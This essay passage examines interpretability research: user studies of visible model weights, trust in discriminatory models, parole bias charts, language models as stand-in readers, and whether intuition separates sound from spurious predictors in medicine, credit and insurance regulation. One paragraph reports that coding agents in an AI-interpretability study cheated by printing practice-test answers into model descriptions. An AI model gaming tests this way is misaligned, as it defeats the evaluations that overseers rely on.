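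The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload explanation. The researchers dropped step 1, which removed that source of anchoring, and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and were asked to take it into account. Without the message, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price. With the message, the difference disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment from the earlier experiments. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 of a standard deviation and was no longer statistically significant.

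This fits the overload explanation, though the evidence is weaker for the more unusual apartment, where some harm may have remained. Besides directing people's attention, the message's request to take the layout into account gave them a strong hint that the model had not done so.

These experiments count against a common argument for interpretable models, that people who see how a prediction was made will catch the bad ones. They count less against premise 1, that people must know the rules to assess a decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights to design test cases it would misprice. They could see at once that adding $350,000 per bathroom would go wrong in a small apartment, and noted that this flaw would have been much harder to find in a black box. Visible weights helped people looking for weaknesses in the whole model, as a regulator would, but hindered people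 pricing one apartment at a time, whose task is closer to what a loan officer usually does.

The participants were laypeople whom the researchers paid between $1 and $2.50. An estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms regardless of what else was on the screen. People may also have distrusted a two-feature model because it did not use six facts they could see.

### Explanations of an unfair model

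Once an apartment sells, a prediction of its price can be checked against the sale price. Several recent studies have tested something closer to whether a decision is justified, by giving people a biased model and recording whether they notice the bias.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a very simple unfair model for *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. It predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the records passed, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right more often, 94.8% of the time.

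Eighty-three people in three groups saw eight candidates and the model's predictions. The first group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a well-known university had developed the system. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others on each feature and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real results. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex. "Trust junk" is a name for such material, which makes people trust a model without telling them anything useful about it.

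People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their mistakes more often came from following the model. They also reported trusting the model more than the group with the least information did.

The results on fairness were less clear. People rated whether the model was fair with respect to race on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the least information gave it 3.9 on average, and both other groups gave it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics differed in the same direction, but not significantly. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

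So extra information can make an unfair model look better. But nobody in this experiment saw the model's rule, which would have fitted in one sentence and revealed the unfairness. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people get a lot of information that is not the basis of the decision.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) did show people which features counted, and got nearly the opposite result. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 818 people saw loan decisions by a model that approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The model was a black box of boosted trees, so participants saw post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model makes its prediction. Most of these showed how much age, education, occupation, working hours and sex each pushed the decision towards yes or no. One pair of applicants differed only in sex, and the man got the loan.

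The researchers compared six popular ways of drawing such explanations. After each decision, people said what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision which way. They also answered questions about bias and trust. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for almost all of this link. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which together give a fall in trust of about 0.63 points per point of comprehension. After accounting for perceived bias, the researchers found no detectable effect of comprehension on trust.

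Correlations like these could have other causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three controlled comparisons, again with effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit figures for each feature's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a busier display of the same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

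The comparison with a fairer model is especially valuable because it shows that people's trust rose when the model deserved it. Correll, Havens and Nourani did not test a fair model, so they could not check whether people would have told it apart from the unfair one. The busier display is worrying because with it people saw less bias in the same model and trusted it more, although they understood the model almost as well as before.

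Some of the perceived bias may have come just from seeing "sex" in a list of features, since some participants also called the fairer model discriminatory. People trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them. This difference, 1.26 standard deviations, was nearly five times the effect of adding explicit figures. People were also poor judges of their own understanding of the model, and their ratings of it had a correlation of only 0.33 with their scores.

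### Charts of bias in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from showing people a chart of the AI's bias when they made decisions. The researchers asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to candidates modelled on real defendants in Florida. They gave copies of each criminal record to candidates of each race and sex, so that no group had worse records than another.

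Each person made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the system was and against whom. The researchers simulated the recommendations, balancing them so that they favoured no group, and generated the charts from random numbers.

The researchers measured the fairness of each participant's own decisions as the difference between how often the participant was right about Black candidates and about white candidates, regardless of which was higher. On average, this gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. The gap between male and female candidates also fell, from 24.5 to 11.0. Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made people fairer.

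The conditions are hard to compare because people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. One extra mistake moves the accuracy gap between races by 25 points when there are four candidates of each race, but by about 6 when there are sixteen. An unbiased person would therefore appear fairer the more decisions they made. Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition, so it is easy to calculate the average gap that chance alone would produce if they were equally accurate for both races.

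| Condition | Candidates of each race | Average gap from luck alone | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27 points | 26.6 points |
| With recommendations | 8 | 19 points | 16.7 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 16 | 14 points | 11.1 points |

Luck alone would account for about 13 of the 15.5 points of the decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. The charts may still have helped, but finding out would require repeating the study with equal numbers.

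Daish and colleagues also found that denials became more accurate. The share of denied candidates who had gone on to reoffend rose from 45.3% when people decided alone to 62.8% with the charts. The 45.3% is odd because half of the candidates reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time must, taken together, be right in more than half of their denials. Averaging across participants probably gave too much weight to people who denied parole to very few candidates, which is more likely when there are only eight.

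Other results give little reason to expect a strong effect. Overall accuracy did not change, and people agreed with the AI about as often with the charts as without them. About 65% correctly identified how biased the system was, and 60% identified whom the bias harmed. Participants also found the version with charts harder to use.

### Why the results differ

More explanation raised trust in an unfair model in the bar-exam study but lowered it in the loan study. The content of the material matters more than the amount. The loan applicants' charts named sex and gave the size of its effect, whereas the bar-exam charts described everything except the two features that the model used. When Kaufman and colleagues added plots without making the model any clearer, people saw less bias and trusted it more, much as they did in the bar-exam study. The apartment experiments fit this pattern too, because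 visible weights gave people more to look at without pointing out the extra bathrooms.

Unlike the other two studies, the parole study recorded how people treated two groups, not what they thought of a model. A person could see that a system is biased and still make biased decisions, or trust a biased system and happen to decide fairly. Even if the parole study's result had been reliable, it would not have contradicted the other two.

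Ratings are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a model is acceptable. A lender could raise its customers' trust by approving more of them, adding charts or leaving out the figure for sex, and a regulator who relied on a survey of trust would reward the lender for any of these changes.

### Whether interpretability needs a user study

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition". On this view, people have to try using a model before anyone can call it interpretable.

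Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) take a different position in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They start with a description of the user, who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity to reason. A model is interpretable for her if it meets three conditions:

1. It uses concepts as she does. If she thinks a change makes an apple bigger, the model's score for size must go up as well.
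2. Its output depends on nothing but those concepts. Changing the background of the photograph must not change the prediction.
3. It combines the concepts only in ways that she can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions would fail.

They argue that once someone has fixed the conditions, a mathematician can prove or a program can measure whether a model meets them, so this step doesn't need a user study. They do want user studies for choosing the conditions, deciding how to display a model, and testing any claim that people can predict what it will do in new cases.

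Some questions about a model don't require tests on people. For example, anyone can prove from the midnight scorecard that the hour never affects an applicant with three missed payments. But the condition about what a person can work through depends on how many steps people can manage, and Slack and colleagues tried to measure this by testing people.

Passing a formal test also shows only that a person could work something out. The two-feature apartment model needs two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, so it would meet any sensible limit on complexity. People could predict its output, but those who saw how it worked were worse at noticing an absurd price than those who did not.

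Defining interpretability by people's behaviour has its own difficulty, because different measures of behaviour give different results. Showing people the weights of the two-feature model made it easier to simulate, no easier to use well and harder to correct. Adding a line of red text changed the last of these results, although the model stayed the same. If interpretability is whatever people can do with a model, it is a property of the model, display, task and reader together, and no single score will describe it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues largely accept this, since they treat interpretability as a hidden property that affects several outcomes in different ways.

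A lender that says its model is interpretable could therefore mean that the model meets certain conditions or that certain people have passed a certain test. These claims need different evidence, so a regulator would have to ask which one the lender is making.

### Language models as readers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to give the same tasks to language models. One common test starts with a program that sorts texts into categories, for example biographies by profession. A language model gets an explanation of how the program works, often with some examples, and has to predict how the program will sort new texts. If the explanation is useful, the language model should predict more accurately with it than without it.

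In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two serious faults in this test. They had chosen the new texts so that the program classified exactly half of them correctly. A reader who knew nothing about the program but always gave the correct category would therefore match it 50% of the time. Yet language models that were given only the task and the category names, with no examples or explanation, matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. They must have reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

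Explanations added little to such scores. In one comparison, an explanation described dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used words like "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence that a person was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. The language models seem to have done most of the sorting without help from the explanations. Slack and colleagues had prevented this with their human participants by using invented data that nobody knew anything about beforehand.

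Poché and colleagues tried to remedy this by replacing the names of the categories with labels such as "Class 0", so that the language model had to learn what they meant. An explanation that only revealed what the labels stood for, for example that Class 0 meant surgeons, beat every real method of explanation, although it contained no information about how the program worked. They recommend that every such test include a worthless explanation of this kind as a check, more cases in which the program is wrong, and several language models. One of the four language models they tried gave different results from the rest.

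These were fairly small language models. Larger ones would probably sort the texts better without help, which could make the shortcut even more likely.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* by asking whether a model is interpretable to an AI agent, since agents increasingly do data analysis themselves. A language model is then the intended reader rather than a substitute for a person.

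They wrote 200 tests, in which a language model reads a printed description of a fitted model and answers questions about it. For instance, the description might say:

y = 2.98 × x0 + 1.97 × x1 + 0.03 × x2 + 0.01

The language model might have to work out what this model predicts when x0 is 2 and the other features are 0 (5.97), which feature matters most, or what value of x0 would produce a given output. The data are synthetic, so the language model cannot answer from general knowledge. A coding agent then repeatedly rewrote the models, looking for ones that predicted well and passed many tests.

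One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the tests the researchers had withheld from the coding agent. It predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN, which passed 17% of those tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much less accurately. When other AI agents had access to a set of the new models, their scores on a data-analysis benchmark rose by 8% to 73%.

These tests don't show that people would find the same models easy to read, which Singh and colleagues call an open question. The tests use text, so they may be unfair to Explainable Boosting Machines, which people usually read as graphs and which had a pass rate of only 49% in one evaluation. Each test also consists of one explicit question, but in the apartment experiments, people who could answer explicit questions about the model still overlooked something they hadn't been asked about.

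The coding agents also cheated by writing some models that printed the answers to the practice tests in their own descriptions. These models did much worse on the tests that the agents had not seen. HingeEBM scored high for a less obvious reason, which is that it prints a simpler equation than the formula it uses to make predictions. The printed equation gives each feature a single straight-line effect, so a reader who works through it perfectly may still get a different answer from the model's.

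## How well intuition separates sound relationships from unsound ones

People who can read a model still have to judge whether the relationships in it are sound. According to premise 4, intuition is good enough for this, because relationships that make sense to people are mostly sound and those that don't are mostly unsound. But people may reject a valid relationship because it seems strange, or accept a false one because it seems plausible.

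### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known case, intuition succeeded. In the mid-1990s, an American research project used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The researchers compared several methods, including one that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

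Caruana and colleagues explained that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than others. Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

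Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, 20% would die at home, and the average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%, so the hospital sends these patients home, where 20% of them die. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, because the patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care. Anyone who knows that asthma makes it harder to breathe would at least be suspicious of a prediction that these patients are at lower risk than average.

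Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one set of records, they scored 0.86 on the ranking measure from the furniture-shop study, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, such as leaving out the asthma feature. They still rejected the networks because they could not find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

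Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of pneumonia patients, using 46 features and ten pairwise terms. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The model has a separate graph for asthma, so an expert can flatten it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs.

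In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the neural networks of the 1990s had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning program had not produced any rules about them. The researchers had judged the asthma rule correctly, but they had no chance to judge these other patterns.

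Intuition was less useful for deciding how to repair the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing additive models, removes the effect of asthma so that patients with asthma get an average risk. It calls this edit conservative, since one might argue that their risk should be above average. Doctors may be sure that asthma raises risk without knowing by how much, and they can't estimate it from the records if few patients with asthma went without intensive care.

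### Explanations that come too easily

The pneumonia model also contained unexpected patterns. The predicted risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the jump at 67, because it changes how active people are, what insurance they have and how readily they see a doctor. They found the jump at 86 harder to explain, but suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently or that the jump might be an accident of the data. The risk also appeared to fall after 100. They thought this was probably an accident too, but added that people who live that long may be unusually hardy.

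These suggestions are sensible, and Caruana and colleagues proposed training the model on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persisted. *Interpretability, Then What?* instead smooths the rise in risk between 81 and 87 to make the model safer, although it says that finding the true effect of age would require causal experiments. If doctors do treat patients over 85 differently, smoothing the curve makes the model less accurate for people in their eighties.

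Selbst and Barocas describe another success for intuition, in which the explanation contributed less than it seemed to. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues studied a neural network that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They used LIME, a post hoc method for explaining individual predictions, and found that the network relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. People recognise this as a mistake at once, because snow is easy to see and is not part of a wolf. They can also easily guess how the mistake arose, since wolves are more likely to be in snowy places.

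While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had stood in the snow and had to look it up. They took this as a sign that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals reversed. This is plausible, since huskies pull sledges and people associate them with snow too.

Their confusion does not affect the verdict on the network. If it identifies animals by the snow behind them, it will fail on other backgrounds, whichever animal it associates with snow. People can see this just from knowing what a wolf is, though the story about where wolves live may make them more confident. To check that story, someone could count the snowy photographs of each animal in the training data.

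### When nothing comes to mind

Selbst and Barocas imagined a pneumonia model that relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. They thought that dismissing this as an accident of the data would be wrong, but that even an expert would have no intuitive explanation for it. Asthma affects breathing, so doctors have a firm expectation about it that the records can contradict, but they have no such expectation about skin cancer.

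Someone determined to explain a link between past skin cancer and pneumonia risk could probably do so whether the data showed a higher or a lower risk. People who have had skin cancer may see doctors regularly, so that somebody notices their pneumonia early, which would lower the risk. Or the cancer treatment may have weakened their immune systems, which would raise it.

An assessor therefore needs a default rule for relationships that seem neither right nor wrong. Selbst and Barocas found that the technical authors remove relationships that are obviously wrong and keep the strange ones. Kim, like Grimmelmann and Westreich, would exclude strange relationships unless the employer can defend them, but only where the model disadvantages a protected group. If assessors applied each rule to every model, the results would be as follows.

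| Relationship | Keep unless obviously wrong | Discard unless explained |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | remove | remove |
| Missed payments raise the risk of default | keep | keep |
| Skin cancer predicts death from pneumonia | keep | remove, unless someone can defend it |
| Likely mistake | keeping a coincidence | losing a real relationship |

Whether it does less harm to discard all strange relationships or keep them all depends on how many are valid and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 70% are valid, and losing a valid one does 1 unit of harm. Discarding them all then does an average of 0.7 units of harm per relationship. If keeping a false one does c units of harm, keeping them all does an average of 0.3 × c. The two rules do equal harm when c is about 2.3.

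A shop loses very little by showing someone the wrong advertisement, so it should keep strange relationships. A hospital does far more harm by sending home a patient who needs a bed, so it might be right to discard strange relationships even though most are valid. An assessor can't use intuition to find out that 70% of them are valid. She can estimate that share only by testing strange relationships on new cases, and once she has tested a particular relationship, she no longer needs a default rule for it.

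### Musical taste and web browsers

Grimmelmann and Westreich imagined a model that predicts job performance from applicants' taste in music. In Selbst and Barocas's account, musical taste is correlated with both performance and membership of a protected group, and performance differs between groups. If nobody can explain why musical taste is correlated with performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is detecting group membership and require the employer to show otherwise.

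Selbst and Barocas objected that some unknown characteristic might affect both musical taste and performance. People cannot explain a characteristic they have not thought of, but it may still exist.

An employer could test the presumption without an explanation by comparing people within the same group, as in the example of the two towns. If musical taste still predicts performance within each group, the model is detecting something other than group membership. When a model uses group membership because its other features contain too little information about performance, Selbst and Barocas also suggested adding better features until membership provides no further information.

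This supports part of the lawyers' position. Employers, unlike rejected applicants, have the records for such a comparison, so it makes sense for them to have to prove their case. But the proof should not depend on giving a plausible explanation. The comparison also works only if the employer measures performance fairly, because a model trained on biased ratings will reproduce their bias.

Kim's example of employees who installed a new web browser and stayed longer in their jobs was a real finding. Selbst and Barocas quote the chief analytics officer of the company involved, whose explanation was that installing a browser showed that someone was "an informed consumer" who had made an active choice.

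Informed people who make active choices might also look for better jobs, so if the data had shown that these employees left sooner, an analyst could have used the same trait to explain it. On Selbst and Barocas's reading, Kim treats the relationship as meaningful if people can successfully tell such a story. An employer with an imaginative analyst could then pass while another with identical data fails. Kim's separate requirement that a model be statistically valid gives better protection against coincidences.

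### Typing errors and late orders

The German furniture shop's data include predictors that are valid but may seem strange. Berg and colleagues calculated how often different groups of customers with a credit score failed to pay.

| Orders | Share not paid |
|---|---|
| All orders | 0.94% |
| With a typing error in the email address | 5.09% |
| From a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Placed at night | 1.97% |
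| With a Yahoo email address | 1.96% |
| Through links on other sites, such as price comparison sites | 0.64% |
| With a T-Online email address | 0.51% |

So the line about midnight in the imaginary scorecard has some basis in fact. Ordering between midnight and 6 a.m. remained one of the strongest predictors when Berg and colleagues controlled for the other traces, and adding the credit score barely changed its effect. But about 98% of customers who ordered at night paid. A shop that refused them all would turn away about fifty customers who would have paid for each one who wouldn't, so a valid relationship doesn't necessarily justify a refusal.

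A lender that rejected all ten traces as strange would predict noticeably less well, because adding them to the credit score improves its result on the ranking measure by about five points. The loss would matter most for the 6% of purchases made by customers whose credit history was too short for a score. For these customers, a model using only the traces scored 68.8% on purchases not used to fit it, about as well as for everyone else. In the version published in 2020, Berg and colleagues also reported that using the traces affected who could get credit and reduced defaults.

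These traces may not be strange at all, because Berg and colleagues offered explanations for most of them. People with iPhones tend to be richer, and T-Online sells to wealthier customers. Buying furniture in the middle of the night may indicate poor self-control. Customers who put their own names in their email addresses defaulted less often, perhaps because they cared about their reputations, as owners who name firms after themselves may. Berg and colleagues admitted that one trace might reflect several traits, and did not try to identify a single cause for each.

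A lender who accepted all these explanations could admit all of those traces, while a stricter lender might reject most of them, and both could say they were following their intuition. Requiring features to be intuitive therefore does not settle which of the shop's features are acceptable.

Leaving out strange relationships does not always cost much. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness. It starts with the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that anyone could achieve with the same information, and gives the share of that gap that a model closes:

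completeness = (naive error − model's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest possible error)

Several studies that Liang reviews found that economic models built on a few sensible assumptions predicted how people value lotteries, or how often they cooperate in a repeated game, almost as well as flexible machine-learning models did. In such cases, relationships that seem strange add little predictive accuracy.

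For the furniture shop, by contrast, the credit score alone is 18.3 points better than guessing on the ranking measure, and the score and traces together are 23.6 points better, so the score provides about 78% of the improvement. This is only a loose use of the measure, because the traces add information rather than make better use of the same information.

### Blood tests at four in the morning

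Hospital records contain even stranger predictors. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to learn whether a laboratory test's result predicted survival three years later better than the time when a doctor ordered the test. For each kind of test, they compared models that used the result with models that used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. All the models accounted for age, sex and race.

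Knowing only that a doctor had ordered a test was informative for 233 of the 272 kinds of test in the study. Either the result or the timing of the test improved the predictions for 174 kinds, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those (68%).

White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be. An abnormal count can be a sign of infection, leukaemia or other illnesses.

| Result | When the doctor ordered the test | Alive three years later |
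|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| High | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| High | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with normal test results at four in the morning did worse than patients with abnormal results in the afternoon. This is because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and don't repeat a test within a day unless they are worried. The timing of a test therefore reflects a doctor's judgment, which may not appear anywhere else in the record.

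Knowledge of how hospitals produce their records is more useful here than knowledge of disease. A nurse who works nights would probably expect the hour of a test to matter, while a specialist who thought only about blood might reject it as absurd. Early-morning tests are more common among patients staying in hospital. Agniel and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounted for some, but not all, of the link between the hour and survival.

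The hour of a test would still be a bad guide to some decisions, because delaying a test until the afternoon would not save a patient, just as giving a patient asthma would not make pneumonia less dangerous. Agniel and colleagues warned that a model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because other hospitals have different routines. An assessor who accepts the explanation should therefore check whether it also applies at the hospital that will use the model.

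Researchers can sometimes measure how much a model depends on what doctors already suspect. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients to predict which complications doctors would record over the next two years. Doctors might have ordered some of the tests while already investigating a complication, so the researchers repeated the evaluation without complications recorded within 90 days of the tests. The model's score for predicting death barely changed, falling from 0.697 to 0.696. Its score for bacterial infections fell by 0.062, partly because the exclusion also removed patients who kept getting infections. Most of the model's predictive ability therefore did not depend on a diagnosis that was already under way.

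### Plausible but false

People tend to test a relationship that looks strange, so a false one may go undetected much longer if it makes sense. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* gives an example from intensive care. Researchers found that blood sugar in critically ill patients varied over the day, and attributed this to the body's internal clock. This was biologically plausible, but later work showed that at least part of the pattern came from testing sicker patients more often.

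For example, one patient might have a constant blood sugar of 200 and another a constant 100. If nurses test both at noon but only the sicker one at midnight, the recorded average will be 150 at noon and 200 at midnight. A researcher who knows about the body's clock will readily explain the rise, although neither patient's blood sugar has changed.

Specialists made this mistake in their own field, so expertise does not fully protect against it. Expert knowledge did better in the pneumonia project, where medical experts had divided measurements such as age into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its score fell by only about 0.01, so the experts' ranges had lost little useful information.

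Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people to find out what makes a rule seem plausible. The rules came from machine-learning programs and covered four subjects. The participants did not prefer short rules, contrary to what researchers commonly assume, and for two of the subjects they slightly preferred longer ones.

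Fürnkranz and colleagues related this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a more general one that includes it. For example, someone might think an applicant is more likely to lose her job and default than to default, although every case in which she does both is also a case in which she defaults. An extra condition can make a rule more convincing by making it more like a story.

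The experiment measured which rules people found plausible, not whether they were right, so it doesn't show how often intuition is wrong. It suggests that detail can make a rule seem plausible without making it more accurate. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Michael Pazzani and colleagues, which found that experts more readily accepted rules whose effects went in the direction they expected. This preference helps when the expectation is right, but it might also lead experts to reject the accurate diabetes model in which a high body-mass index appeared to lower the risk.

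*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty biases that might affect how people read rules. One is that people pay too much attention to how often a rule was right and too little to how many cases it covered. The paper's example uses two rules that predict good ratings for films from 2006. One applies to films in English and is right 80% of the time. The other applies to films by a particular director and is right 90% of the time, but it covers about a tenth as many films.

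Suppose the rule about English was right for 80 films out of 100 and the rule about the director for 9 out of 10. If the true rate of good films were only 70% in both cases, the director would have a 15% chance of making at least 9 good films out of 10, while the chance of at least 80 good films out of 100 would be under 2%. The rule about the director looks better, but the evidence for it is much weaker. People can also easily make up a story about a talented director, which might discourage them from asking how many films he made.

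Kliegr and colleagues noted that even psychologists who know statistics make this mistake. Showing counts such as "80 out of 100" instead of percentages reduces errors, so a lender could help its assessors by printing the number of past cases behind each rule.

Another bias is that people tend to check their explanations by looking for cases that fit them. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule is that the numbers go up. Someone who thinks they must go up by two may propose 10, 12, 14, hear that it fits, and feel sure of the wrong rule. Proposing 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake. An assessor who believes that night-time shoppers lack self-control might likewise search the files for impulsive customers but not for nurses who work night shifts.

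Kliegr and colleagues took these results from general psychology and called for experiments on machine-learning rules. The apartment-price experiments are consistent with these results, since showing people a model's weights did not reliably help them notice absurd predictions.

### What intuition needs

In the asthma and snow cases, people could recognise the feature and already knew something relevant about it. Selbst and Barocas add a third element, being able to tell a story about why the feature matters. But people can also tell such stories about false relationships, and often about both a relationship and its opposite. A story is useful evidence only if it implies something else that an assessor can check.

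| Relationship | Story | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | Patients with asthma get intensive care | See where hospitals sent them |
| Snow indicates a wolf | Wolves live in snowy places | Show the network huskies in snow |
| A new browser predicts a long stay in the job | People who install one make active choices | Measure that trait in another way |
| Night-time orders predict default | Night-time shoppers lack self-control | Look separately at people who work nights |
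| Tests at 4 a.m. predict death | Doctors test only sick patients at night | Compare patients staying in hospital with others |

Someone has to carry out the check and treat a failure as evidence against the story. The employer with the browser data, for example, could measure how readily new staff make active choices in other matters. If this measure did not predict how long they stayed, the analyst's story would be less credible, although the browser might still be a valid predictor for some other reason.

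Intuition is therefore most reliable when a relationship contradicts a well-founded belief. Doctors knew from sources other than the pneumonia records that asthma is dangerous, so their knowledge was independent evidence against the model. A mere impression that a relationship is sensible or strange adds little evidence. People who find it sensible may have made up the reason after seeing the result.

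Premise 4 holds for some unsound relationships, but not for sound and unsound relationships in general. It holds even less well when the question is whether a relationship is justified, as Kim's example of the commuting distance shows.

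## Where regulators ask for an intuitive link

An American insurer that prices car or home insurance with a predictive model may have to explain to state regulators why each feature should affect the risk of a claim. Few legal rules come closer to requiring intuitive features. American credit law and European data protection law mostly entitle people to learn which facts affected a decision, whether or not those facts make sense to them.

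### How a state reviews an insurance model

State laws generally forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Insurers file their rates with each state, along with information about any model used to set them. Some states must approve the rates before insurers can use them, while others let insurers use them as soon as they file.

Most models for car and home insurance are generalised linear models, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a prediction, such as the expected cost of claims. The insurer turns the results into relativities, numbers that multiply a basic premium. A relativity of 1.25 raises the premium by a quarter.

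Many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own to check such models. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organisation of state regulators, wrote guidance for them in a white paper, NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020). Its staff also review models for states that ask. A draft manual by NAIC (2025) describes the process:

1. The state collects the documents on a checklist from the insurer.
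2. NAIC staff write a confidential report, which only regulators can read.
3. The state sends its objections to the insurer, and the staff review the answers.
4. If important questions remain, the state arranges a call with the insurer.

The state has to decide whether a model complies with state law. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting the model, and they do not test whether its features are correlated with characteristics that insurers are not allowed to use.

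In its *Predictive Modeling Checklist* of February 2024, Arizona's insurance department (DIFI) asks insurers for a "rational explanation for each modeled variable" that covers why it would plausibly affect insurance risk. Insurers must also describe where their data came from, how much was missing and how they filled the gaps. They must define every variable, give its weight, and provide charts comparing predictions with actual results. The department also wants 100 sample records, five worked examples of a premium, an account of how customers can correct errors in their data, and a promise to keep the modelling data for seven years.

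### What counts as a rational explanation

Arizona's request resembles the request for a rational explanation in the white paper, where NAIC ranked each item of information by when a regulator would need it. Regulators need level 1 items to begin a review, and level 4 items only if they have serious concerns. The rational explanation is at level 3, so a regulator would typically ask for it if earlier answers left concerns unresolved.

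The insurer then has to explain why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the number or cost of claims. The explanation should go beyond correlation, but "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If the insurer has no explanation, the regulator may examine the variable more closely. For example, an insurer that used data on murder or theft to predict wind damage would have to justify that choice.

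The regulator treats a strange relationship as a reason to investigate. This is a compromise between keeping every such relationship that isn't obviously wrong and discarding every one that nobody can explain. In later guidance on another type of linear model, the NAIC similarly suggested that regulators with little time compare predicted and actual results for selected variables, including those without an intuitive relationship to loss.

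The requests differ in what the insurer has to explain. The white paper covers both the relevance and the direction of an effect. For additive models, NAIC also tells regulators to assess whether each curve has "an intuitive shape". Arizona's wording covers only relevance. An insurer could satisfy it by explaining why length of residence matters, even if its prices rose and fell with length of residence as oddly as the points did in the old credit scorecard.

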